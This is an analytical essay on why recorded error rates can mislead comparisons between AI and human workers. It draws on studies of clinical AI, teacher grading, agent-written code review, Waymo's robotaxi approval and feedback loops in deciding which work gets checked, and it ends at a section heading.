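Independent reviewers can judge work without an answer key, but they often disagree. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. About half of the clinicians had an AI tool that read their records during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who rated visits for errors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Most of the paper's authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model powers the tool.

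The physicians agreed only weakly on whether an error was present, with a kappa of 0.26. Kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two physicians each find an error in a third of visits, which is roughly the diagnostic error rate that the Penda figures imply for clinicians without the tool. They would agree on 56% of visits even if they picked those visits at random, mostly because both would find nothing wrong. With a kappa of 0.26, they would agree on about 67%. When one finds an error, the other would find one in the same visit only about half the time.

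Other studies have also found low agreement between reviewers, as at Penda. Fox and colleagues cite one in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, and agreed at 0.24 on a similar scale. They also cite a test of the PDQI-9, the questionnaire behind Reddy's results, on 220 emergency department notes, in which two ratings of the same note had a correlation of 0.07.

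Palm and colleagues reported much better agreement on hallucinations, at 0.94, but their measure compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random answers would give. It is high whenever most notes contain no hallucination and both reviewers say so. Their former colleagues at Suki are less confident. *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* describes Suki's later test on 84 pairs of AI notes, in which raters could not agree on what counted as a hallucination. Suki has an interest in this argument because it is exploring its own rubric, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*.

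A comparison can still be useful when reviewers agree only weakly, but it usually makes the two sides look more alike than they are. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of real errors and wrongly flag 10% of correct tasks, whoever did the work, would agree about as weakly as the physicians in the Penda study.

| Worker | True errors in 1,000 tasks | Errors caught | False flags | Recorded errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
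| People | 100 | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| AI | 60 | 42 | 94 | 136 |

The AI makes 40% fewer errors than the people but appears to make only 15% fewer. More than half of the recorded errors for both the AI and the people are false flags, and because each gets a similar number of them, the percentage difference looks much smaller than it is. Checking more tasks with the same reviewers would make the 15% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 40%.

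By this reasoning, the tool at Penda may have prevented a larger share of errors than the physicians' ratings suggest. AI raters did find a larger difference, with GPT-4.1's ratings showing a reduction of 19% in diagnostic errors and 22% in treatment errors. GPT-4.1 may have been more consistent than the physicians, or it may have favoured records shaped by advice from another OpenAI model.

The physicians also judged the visits from the clinicians' written records. A tool that reminds clinicians to fill in a patient's history could reduce recorded errors by improving the paperwork, even if the care stayed the same. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the study compared clinicians who had AI help with clinicians who did not, it can't show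 whether AI working alone does better or worse than people.

Random disagreement is also unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in Reddy's study. If raters don't know who wrote a note and score it erratically, their mistakes affect AI and human notes alike and tend to cancel out. A shared dislike of AI's writing style could produce a large gap, since AI notes are often long and easy to recognise. Palm's reviewers gave the AI notes their lowest marks for brevity.

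The risk of a misleading comparison is greater when different reviewers check the AI and human work. In the sample that Fox and colleagues reviewed, two AI models given the same strict instruction found errors in 27.8% and 54.8% of the same notes. If a hospital used one model to check its AI scribe's notes and the other to check its clinicians' notes, one set would appear about twice as likely to contain errors, even if both were equally good.

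## Do reviewers catch more errors when they know an AI did the work?

In the fairest comparisons of clinical notes, reviewers did not know whether an AI or a person had written each note, but at work they usually do. Clinicians know when they are signing an AI scribe's note, and some software companies label AI-written code. Reviewers will catch a larger share of the AI's errors than of people's if this knowledge makes them look harder, and a smaller share if it makes them trust the work more.

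This section is about whether reviewers find and correct errors, not how harshly they judge them. Reviewers may judge an AI's mistake more harshly than a colleague's, but that affects the recorded error rate only if their harshness determines which errors get recorded.

### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

The cleanest test keeps the work the same and changes only who reviewers are told did it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and the others that an AI grading system had.

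The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had answered four of five parts correctly and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had answered only one part correctly and deserved 2. Each teacher saw one version, with a list showing which answers were right, and then gave a mark of their own. The researchers measured how much of the error remained:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

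A teacher who restored the fair mark had a gap of 0, and one who left the 5 standing had a gap of 3.

| Version | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had made it. On average, they removed 1.4 points of the three-point error when they attributed it to an AI and 1.6 points when they attributed it to a colleague. Goulas and colleagues describe the remaining error as 22% larger for the AI, which is the adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by 1.384. The raw difference is only 0.200, or 14%. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics shouldn't change much in a randomised experiment, so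 the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The label made no clear difference for lenient marks. The confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions.

The list of right and wrong answers let teachers work out the fair mark by counting, so the experiment tests whether they were willing to overrule the mark more than whether they could spot the mistake. This hardly matters for an error record, since an error that a reviewer sees and lets stand goes unrecorded, just like one that nobody noticed. But real marking is harder and has consequences for students, whereas this survey took a median of about seven minutes and affected nobody's grade. Teachers also never saw a correct mark, so the results can't show whether an AI label leads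 to more false flags.

### Why harsh and lenient marks gave different results

After marking, the teachers rated the original marker, either a colleague or an AI, on ability, fairness, responsibility and two other qualities. They rated a harsh colleague lower than a lenient one, but rated the AI about the same whether it had marked harshly or leniently. The AI's ratings therefore compared more favourably with a colleague's when both had marked harshly than when both had marked leniently. Goulas et al. suggest that people take harshness as a sign of competence.

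In the statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each separately and the two overlap. For lenient marks, teachers' low opinion of the AI was associated with stricter correction, which cancelled out any tendency to defer to it.

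This explanation has weaker support than the finding. The analysis implies that the AI label raised teachers' opinion of the grader's ability in the harsh version, but Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so those who had left the AI's mark unchanged may have rated the AI's ability higher to justify that decision.

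The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but an employer shouldn't assume that its most technically confident staff will be the best at catching an AI's mistakes.

### Do sceptics catch more?

People who know that an AI did the work may still differ in how much they trust it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one.

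A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who viewed AI favourably, but they also rejected more correct figures.

This pattern could mean that sceptics are just more willing to call something wrong. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a participant who tended to reject figures would have been more accurate even without being better at spotting errors. In a workplace where only 6% of tasks contain an error, the same tendency could add more false alarms than caught errors.

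The experiment by Beck and colleagues shows that a company's choice of reviewers could affect its AI's recorded error rate. It can't show that knowing about the AI changed how many errors reviewers caught, because no group believed that a person had extracted the figures. Reviewers who are suspicious of AI may be just as suspicious of their colleagues.

Detection also depended on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions provided. They also rejected fewer figures, right or wrong, when they had to supply the correct value themselves. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

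Warning people about AI errors might make them more alert. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of unwarned participants. But the warning may also have made people more inclined to say they saw errors. The warned group estimated that the AI erred 24.4% of the time and the unwarned group 20.5%, which was not a significant difference.

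### Who reviews an agent's code?

Code review provides evidence from ordinary work. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues and automated tools can check before someone merges it into the main version. AI agents now submit pull requests too, and reviewers can often see that an agent wrote them.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people in the same projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The table gives their counts as shares of all pull requests, including those nobody reviewed.

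| Review received | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Any review, by a person or an AI | 71% | 65% |
| At least one review by a person | 30% | 31% |
| Reviews by people only | 6% | 17% |
| Human comments per request, not counting commands to AI agents or other tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The extra reviews of agents' requests in the first row came from AI reviewers. People looked at about the same share of both groups' requests and wrote fewer comments on the agents'. A manager who saw only the first row would miss this and conclude that agents' work gets more scrutiny.

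About a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were commands to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on people's requests. Leaving these commands out of the count may understate how many errors people caught, because a reviewer who tells an agent to fix a failing test has found something wrong. Some of the comments still counted only express thanks or approval.

Contributors who submit a lot of code can also distort a comparison of review rates. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied merged pull requests in public AI projects up to June 2026. After excluding accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of requests, they found that people had reviewed about 80% of the requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for requests with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

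The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so that the most prolific people no longer dominated the average. This suggests that reviewers skipped more AI-written changes because prolific contributors used AI more and had a smaller share of their work reviewed, not because an AI had written the changes.

The automated accounts had the lowest review rate. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only where it left a trace, so their "non-AI" group must include some AI-written code. That would make any real difference in how people review AI-written and human-written code look smaller than it is.

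### A 15.8-point penalty that mostly isn't one

One might expect reviewers to look hardest at an agent's work where a mistake would be most dangerous. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five AI agents and identified 1,293 whose main purpose was security, such as fixing a vulnerability or tightening a login system. Among closed requests, project maintainers had merged 61.5% of the security changes and 77.3% of the others.

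The five agents differ greatly in how often maintainers accept their work and in how much of it concerns security. These differences could help explain why maintainers seem far more wary of an agent's work when it concerns security.

| Agent | Pull requests | Share about security | Security changes merged | Other changes merged | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 1.3% | 86.6% | 85.8% | −0.8 |
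| Copilot | 4,970 | 10.0% | 49.6% | 55.5% | 5.9 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 7.6% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 3.7 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 5.0% | 76.5% | 74.5% | −2.0 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 14.6% | 58.6% | 73.6% | 15.0 |

Codex submitted about two-thirds of all requests. Maintainers merged most of Codex's requests, but few of those concerned security. Most of the security changes came from Copilot and Devin, and maintainers rejected almost half of their requests, whether or not they concerned security. The overall figures therefore largely compare Copilot and Devin with Codex.

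The five penalties average about 4 points when weighted by how many security changes each agent submitted. That is only about a quarter of the overall penalty, and maintainers may be just as cautious about security changes that people write. Claude Code's 15-point penalty may be real, but it is based on fewer than 70 security changes.

Siddiq and colleagues also found that security changes by agents typically waited 3.9 hours for a decision, compared with about seven minutes for agents' other changes. The mix of agents could also explain part of this difference.

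### More errors or a harder look?

Even in a well-matched comparison, AI work may draw more comments or rejections because reviewers know an AI did it or because the work itself differs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company that labels changes it attributes to AI. The study compared labelled and unlabelled changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer merged. After that, AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments than unlabelled ones and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or rejection.

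Suppose reviewers write one comment for each error they catch, and catch half of the errors in unlabelled changes. They would write 9% more comments on AI-labelled changes if those contained 9% more errors and reviewers still caught half. They would also do so if the number of errors were the same but they caught 54.5% of the errors in AI-labelled changes. The AI-labelled changes could even contain 10% fewer errors, if reviewers caught about 61% of them. The number of comments can't show which of these is true.

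Many review comments aren't about errors. He and colleagues found that the AI-labelled changes went through no more rounds of review than the others, so the extra comments may have been questions that didn't lead to rework. But Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-generated code.

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people who review code. The respondents did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change. They wanted a clear explanation, a limited scope, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. A reviewer may therefore reject correct code because nobody can explain it, and counting that rejection as an AI error would add a false flag. But the survey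 records only what reviewers say they do, and they may be harder or easier on AI than they realise.

### Separating defects from a busy week

If reviewers let more faults through in AI-written code, that code should need more repairs later. He et al. tested this by checking whether the author of a merged change opened a bug fix in the same project within seven days. Such fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-labelled changes than after unlabelled ones. On its own, this result suggests that AI-written changes contain more defects.

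But people who are using AI heavily may simply be producing more of everything that week. To test this, the researchers used a placebo outcome, a result that the suspected cause should not affect. A defect in Monday's change may force its author to write a fix on Wednesday, but it gives the author no reason to build an additional feature. A burst of activity should increase both. The rise in new features therefore gives an estimate of how much fixes would have risen without any additional defects:

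excess fixes = rise in follow-up fixes − rise in follow-up features.

Authors also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often after an AI-labelled change. Subtracting this from the apparent 5.3-point increase in defects leaves 0.5 points. The study's own estimate of this excess is 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78). After 14 days, the estimate was 0.6 points, also indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the apparent increase in defects seems to reflect a general increase in activity.

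The subtraction assumes that a busy period adds the same number of percentage points to fixes and features. Features were more common to begin with (58.0% against 45.5%), so their 4.8-point rise was a relative increase of about 8%. If activity had also raised fixes by 8%, it would account for 3.8 of the 5.3 points, leaving an excess of 1.5. Most of the rise is still not due to defects, but the remainder is too uncertain to be given as precisely 0.3.

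Later fixes are also an unreliable measure of whether a change introduced a fault. A fix may repair an older fault, a colleague may repair the new one, or the new fault may not surface for months. He and colleagues sorted changes into fixes and features mainly by their titles, and AI tools may title the same work differently from people.

Even a perfect measure of later fixes would not be enough to work out how many errors reviewers caught, because the number left after a merge depends on both how many there were at the start and what share reviewers missed. If AI-labelled changes started with fewer errors but reviewers missed a larger share of them, they could need as many later fixes as other code.

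### Volume matters more than the label

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the amount of code affected review more than the AI label did. Engineers were about as likely to review an AI-labelled change as another change by the same author in the same month. But the number of pull requests roughly tripled as AI use spread, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

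AI work therefore got more scrutiny in one respect, since each AI-labelled change drew slightly more comments and a longer review. It got less where agents or automated accounts submitted so much that people read only a small part of it, and where teachers let an AI's harsh mark stand. The lighter review at this company also affected code that people wrote, so it lowered the capture probability for both human and AI errors.

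The measured effects of the AI label are small compared with the effect needed to reverse a ranking. In the 1,000-task example, the AI looks worse than the people only if its errors are more than 1.67 times as likely to be captured as theirs. Teachers removed 12% to 19% less of a harsh error when they thought an AI had made it, and reviewers wrote 9% more comments on AI-labelled code. Both results suggest that knowing an AI did the work matters less than whether anyone reviews it, although neither figure is a capture ratio.

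That comparison relies on a single experiment about marking, because none of the code-review studies randomly assigned the label. Their AI-labelled changes contained different code from the rest, so a difference in comments, rejections or fixes could come from the code, the reviewers or both. To separate the two, researchers would need to plant a known number of errors in a piece of code and show reviewers that same code under different labels.

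## How do unequal records distort deployment and oversight decisions?

Managers use error records to decide whether an AI or a person should do a job and how closely to check each. If the records capture one side's errors more completely, both decisions can go wrong.

### Picking the lower recorded rate

In the 1,000-task example, people make 100 errors and the AI makes 60, but the record contains 30 of the people's errors and 54 of the AI's. A manager who relies on the recorded rates keeps the people and accepts 40 more errors per 1,000 tasks than the AI would have made, or 4,000 more a year at 100,000 tasks. The mistake is hard to notice afterwards because only 30 errors per 1,000 tasks are recorded, compared with 54 if the manager had chosen the AI.

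AI and human errors may not be equally harmful. Suppose an AI error does k times as much harm as a human one. By the true counts, the AI does less total harm if 60k is less than 100, so if k is below 1.67. By the recorded counts, it appears to do less only if 54k is less than 30, so if k is below 0.56. If k is between those two values, the manager picks the wrong worker. If AI errors are twice as harmful as human ones, the manager is right to keep the people, but only by chance, since the record is still flawed.

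The opposite mistake is to deploy an AI too early. In the example with hidden AI errors, the AI makes 150 errors per 1,000 tasks, of which 45 are recorded, while people make 100, of which 60 are recorded. A manager who replaces the people with the AI gets 50 more errors per 1,000 tasks but sees recorded errors fall by a quarter.

| Case | Choice based on recorded rates | Extra errors per 1,000 tasks | Recorded errors, compared with the other choice | Choice is wrong if an AI error costs |
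|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors more visible | Keep the people | 40 | 24 fewer | 0.56 to 1.67 times a human error |
| AI errors hidden | Deploy the AI | 50 | 15 fewer | 0.67 to 1.33 times a human error |

The cost of an error also depends on whether anyone stops it in time. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from each decision into three parts:

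expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure leads to harm × average severity of the harm.

Suppose errors enter the record because a reviewer catches and fixes them before they do harm. Only the uncaught errors then matter. In the first case, the AI has 6 of these and the people have 70, so an AI error would have to be almost 12 times as harmful as a human one to justify keeping the people. In the second case, the AI has 105 and the people have 40. Unlike a long list of crashes or injured patients, a long list of errors caught in review may therefore be a sign of safety.

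### The vote on San Francisco's robotaxis

A comparison of unequal records featured in a deployment decision in 2023. Waymo needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, and the city's transport and planning agencies objected. *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), which the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) and two other city bodies filed, put Waymo's rate at 104 injuries per 100 million miles, 1.3 times the national average of 80.

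The Waymo figure is based on only two injury crashes in about 1.9 million miles, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 13 to 376 per 100 million miles. The national figure is based on police reports, which miss about 32% of injury crashes. If they miss the same share of injuries, the human rate rises to about 118 and exceeds Waymo's.

Other flaws in the comparison favoured Waymo. The city counted injury crashes for Waymo but injured people for human drivers, and it may have counted some of Waymo's miles twice. SFMTA called the analysis preliminary and asked the commission to have experts extend it. The commission's draft had also relied on thin evidence. It said Waymo's driverless cars had caused no injury crashes in California, but the city replied that Waymo had reported at least four with its automation switched on. Both statements could be true if the Waymo cars in those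 four crashes had safety drivers on board.

Consumer Watchdog (2023), a campaign group, repeated the 1.3 figure in a letter urging the commission to refuse. The flawed comparison did not decide the outcome. The commission approved the service on 10 August by three votes to one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) based the approval on Waymo having met the programme's requirements and submitted a complete application with a reasonable safety plan.

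There is very little direct evidence that unequal recording has reversed a deployment decision, and no published study seems to document an organisation choosing the worse worker because of it. Proving such a case would require the true error rates of both the AI and the humans, and an organisation that had those would have no reason to rely on its incident file. The worked examples show that such reversals can happen, but nobody knows how often they do.

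### When past errors decide who gets checked

Recorded errors also influence which tasks an organisation reviews, and therefore which errors it records next. Suppose the people and the AI each complete 1,000 tasks a month. Reviewers can open 1,200 of the 2,000 tasks, and they spot every error in the tasks they open. They start with 900 of the AI's tasks and 300 of the people's, so they record 54 AI errors and 30 human errors, as before.

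The manager could then move 50 checks each month to the side with more recorded errors, or divide all 1,200 checks in proportion to last month's recorded errors. The table gives the AI's figure first and the people's second.

| Month | Tasks checked, moving 50 a month | Errors recorded | Tasks checked, dividing in proportion | Errors recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 and 300 | 54 and 30 | 900 and 300 | 54 and 30 |
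| 2 | 950 and 250 | 57 and 25 | 771 and 429 | 46 and 43 |
| 3 | 1,000 and 200 | 60 and 20 | 623 and 577 | 37 and 58 |
| 7 and later | 1,000 and 200 | 60 and 20 | 200 and 1,000 | 12 and 100 |

If the manager moves 50 checks a month to the AI's work, the distortion grows until reviewers open every AI task. The AI then looks three times as error-prone as the people, although it makes 40% fewer errors. Dividing the checks in proportion to recorded errors corrects the ranking by the third month, because reviewers find more errors per check in the people's work, but it then overcorrects. By the seventh month, reviewers open all of the people's tasks, and the people look more than eight times as error-prone as the AI, when the true ratio is 1.67.

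If AI and humans both made errors in 10% of tasks, dividing checks in proportion to recorded errors would never correct the initial imbalance. Reviewers would record 90 AI errors and 30 human errors every month, so they would split the next month's checks three to one again.

These results assume that true error rates stay constant, that the number of checks is fixed and that reviewers raise no false flags. They also depend on the manager comparing totals. Dividing each total by the number of tasks checked gives the correct error rates from the first month, 54 ÷ 900 = 6% for the AI and 30 ÷ 300 = 10% for the people. This works only if reviewers pick tasks at random. If they pick tasks that look suspicious, errors per check will overstate the true error rate.

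The number of tasks checked probably matters more than how tired or rushed the reviewers are. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated AI agents making triage decisions and compared an auditor that had time to review every case with one limited to one review per turn. The limited auditor covered 65.6% of cases. It caught bias in 85.7% of the cases it reviewed, against 81.6% for the other auditor, a difference that could be due to chance. However, 43.8% of biased outcomes left no trace with the limited auditor, against 18.4% with the other. Human reviewers may well get worse under pressure in a way that the simulated one did not.

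Predictive policing is the best-studied example of this loop. Police go where past records suggest there is crime, and what they find there becomes part of the record. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) using an urn of balls in two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

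When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run division of patrols is random and depends on the starting mix of balls in the urn. When officers find crime on 10% of visits to one and 11% of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the top one should have received about 57% of the patrols but ended up with all of them.

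Residents call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so the crimes they report weaken the loop, but they don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues correct for the loop by giving a discovered crime less weight the more often police visit the area, which serves the same purpose as dividing errors by the number of checks. These simulations assume that patrols find crime in proportion to how much there is. They show that the loop can occur under simple rules, but not how strong it is in any real police force.

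A similar loop can affect individual workers. Sharvit and Mandel (2026), in *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection*, study medical histories that lead to more testing. A man whose father had prostate cancer is more likely to get screened, and his father's cancer may have been found only through screening. If the history does not affect the true risk, its apparent effect equals the ratio of the detection probabilities with and without that history.

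Suppose every worker has a 10% chance of making an error in a given week. A manager catches 90% of errors by workers who had an error recorded the week before, and 30% of everyone else's. The recorded rates are 9% and 3%, so one error seems to triple the risk of another. Incomplete detection can also make a real effect look smaller. If an error truly raised the next week's risk from 10% to 20%, and the manager caught 30% of errors in both groups, Sharvit and Mandel's formula gives an apparent ratio of about 1.85 instead of 2. The ratio falls because some workers with clean records made errors that nobody noticed, which raises the error rate in the comparison group.

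Checking where past errors occurred can still catch more errors. In the table, dividing checks in proportion raises the monthly catch from 84 errors to 112. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) tested a similar method on 9,505 restaurant and food inspections in Santa Clara County, California. With enough staff for 30% of inspections, scheduling by past violations would have found major violations 69 days sooner than inspecting in date order. But it anticipated none of the eight closures for vermin. A second method, based on signs of trouble in customers' online reviews, flagged seven, although four of those alerts came on the day of the closure. An organisation that checks its AI and its staff according to past errors likewise needs evidence that doesn't depend on those checks, such as customer complaints.

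### Penalising whichever side was tested

Managers must also decide how much weight to give known errors. Distrust of statistical predictions goes back to at least the 1950s, but the idea of "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In their experiments, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when it had been more accurate than the human alternative.

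*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested whether this depends on which method people regard as normal, in two online studies with 1,199 participants in total. In the first, a college tested either a human admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, and the officer or algorithm missed 16 of the 30 students who had failed to graduate. The researchers told some participants that human officers were the established method, used for ten years and by 85% of the industry, and told others the same about algorithms. The second study used the same design with a check of loudspeakers that missed 12 of 30 faulty ones.

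Participants rated how serious and worrying the errors were on a scale from 1 to 6. When human officers were the established method, they rated an algorithm's errors 5.01 and a human's identical errors 4.23. When algorithms were established, the ratings were 4.91 for the algorithm and 4.60 for the human. The gap also shrank in the loudspeaker study, from 0.68 points to 0.23. People therefore seem to judge algorithms more harshly partly because they react against whatever is new.

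Each participant saw test results for only one side. Anyone who then had to choose between the two was comparing known errors with no information about the other side. Tariq and colleagues report how many participants recommended the side that had erred. The rest must have chosen the untested side, the only other option, so support for the algorithm in each condition can be calculated.

| Scenario | Established method | Chose the algorithm when it was tested | Chose the algorithm when the human was tested |
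|---|---|---|---|
| College admissions | Human | 11% | 45% |
| College admissions | Algorithm | 19% | 82% |
| Loudspeaker checks | Human | 6% | 52% |
| Loudspeaker checks | Algorithm | 31% | 93% |

Changing which side was tested shifted support for the algorithm by 34 to 63 percentage points. Across both studies, about three-quarters of participants recommended the untested side. Their answers about whether to keep a method after seeing it err followed the same pattern. On another six-point scale, the average was above the midpoint only for humans who were the established method (3.62 for admissions and 3.54 for loudspeakers), and it was lowest for algorithms that were not the established method (1.86 and 1.59).

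Preferring the untested side can be reasonable, because missing more than half of the students who will fail is a poor result and a participant could expect the alternative to do better. But an organisation that tests only its AI before each decision will tend to keep its staff, however many errors they make. The scenarios were fictional and the participants had nothing at stake, so real managers' preferences may shift by a different amount.

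People don't always react more strongly to AI errors. *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (Qin, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) reports an experiment with 250 people in which human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the error was minor or severe. Someone can be angrier with a person and still judge an algorithm's error to be more serious, and the studies measured different things.

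### Why an operator might record less

An organisation that looks hard for its own errors and publishes them can appear worse than one that doesn't. If it also pays a penalty for each recorded error, it has a financial reason to stop looking. If a regulator fined the company in the main example $1,000 per recorded error, the company would pay $54,000 for its AI's 54 recorded errors. Cutting its capture probability from 90% to 30% would leave only 18 errors on record and save $36,000 without preventing any errors. With capture still at 90%, the company would have to prevent 40 of the AI's 60 errors to save as much.

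Hospitals have an incentive to scan fewer patients for blood clots. Bilimoria and colleagues warned in *Evaluation of surveillance bias* that scanning more patients worsens a hospital's quality score. According to *The role of early venous duplex screening*, the US government's patient safety indicators, which include clots after surgery, are used in ranking surgical programmes and setting financial penalties for hospitals. Ric Day, a specialist in hospital safety, told MJA InSight (2013) that such measures could create a "perverse incentive" to game the system.

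Evidence that hospitals respond to penalties by recording less is indirect. *Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate of Admitting Facility Does Not Predict Mortality* reviews research on US schemes that penalise hospitals for infections and other harms that patients acquire there. The recorded rate of targeted harms fell from 99 to 86 per 1,000 discharges between 2014 and 2017. But studies found that deaths within 30 days did not decline after one penalty scheme began, and that the harms it targeted fell no more than other harms. Less complete recording could produce this pattern, but so could a real fall in harms that rarely kill, or a general improvement in care unrelated to the penalties.

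One alternative is to judge hospitals by the care they give, such as whether staff take steps to prevent clots. *What do you do when evidence changes?* reports Bilimoria's view that existing measures of this kind were also inadequate, because they cover only the 24 hours around an operation. Similarly, an AI operator could be judged partly by how it monitors and corrects the system. This would avoid punishing the operator for finding errors, although it could reward monitoring that finds very little.

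Regulators can also penalise missing reports. The US road safety regulator can fine robotaxi companies for each day they fail to report a crash, which makes hiding one expensive if someone else is likely to notice. The threat of a fine is weak for errors that only the operator can see and for figures it has no duty to release. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes both its crashes and its mileage in usable detail.

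The kind of checking may also affect how honestly people report. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported and penalized them if a check exposed a lie. Participants exaggerated more to a machine than to a person when the rules of the check were vague, but there was no significant difference when the rules were clear. An employer that uses opaque software to verify its staff's error reports could therefore get less honest reports, though a dice game is very different from a workplace.

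### Reasons to watch AI more closely

A regulator may have good reasons to examine AI more closely than people even if the two have equal error rates. One is that every copy of an AI system shares the same flaws. Waymo describes its system as a highly experienced driver because each car benefits from what the whole fleet has learned. SFMTA replied in a footnote that the cars must also share weaknesses, so one error could count as, for example, 200 errors if 200 cars would have made it.

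When cars share a flaw, it is fair to take one car's error as a warning about the whole fleet, but multiplying recorded errors by the number of cars would inflate the error rate. Suppose 200 cars share a flaw that causes an error once every 10,000 miles, and each drives 1,000 miles. The fleet will make about 20 errors, and a complete record will contain all 20. Multiplying them by 200 would add 3,980 errors that never happened.

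Shared flaws make it more likely that many errors happen at once. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed software that reactivated old code, and lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff could stop it. An incident file might count the whole episode as one error. Srivastava and Sah use the case to argue for better testing and faster ways to halt automated systems. But one correction can also repair every copy of a system, while an employer has to retrain staff one by one.

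AI can also fail in unfamiliar ways that existing records don't cover. In January 2023 a driverless Waymo car entered a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. In April another blocked a fire engine. Neither event would affect a crash rate. Watching AI closely is a sensible way to discover such failures, but the resulting list isn't comparable to a record of human drivers that leaves out similar events. People block fire engines too, but the city's tally of incidents covered only driverless cars.

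SFMTA also pointed out that California police could not, at the time, ticket a driverless car for a moving violation. Violations that could cost a person their licence had no obvious consequence for Waymo. The commission could still suspend or revoke the company's permit, but that is a drastic response to an illegal turn. This gap in the law is a reason to monitor the company more closely until lawmakers close it, but it does not show how often the cars make errors.

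### A stricter standard or a biased measurement?

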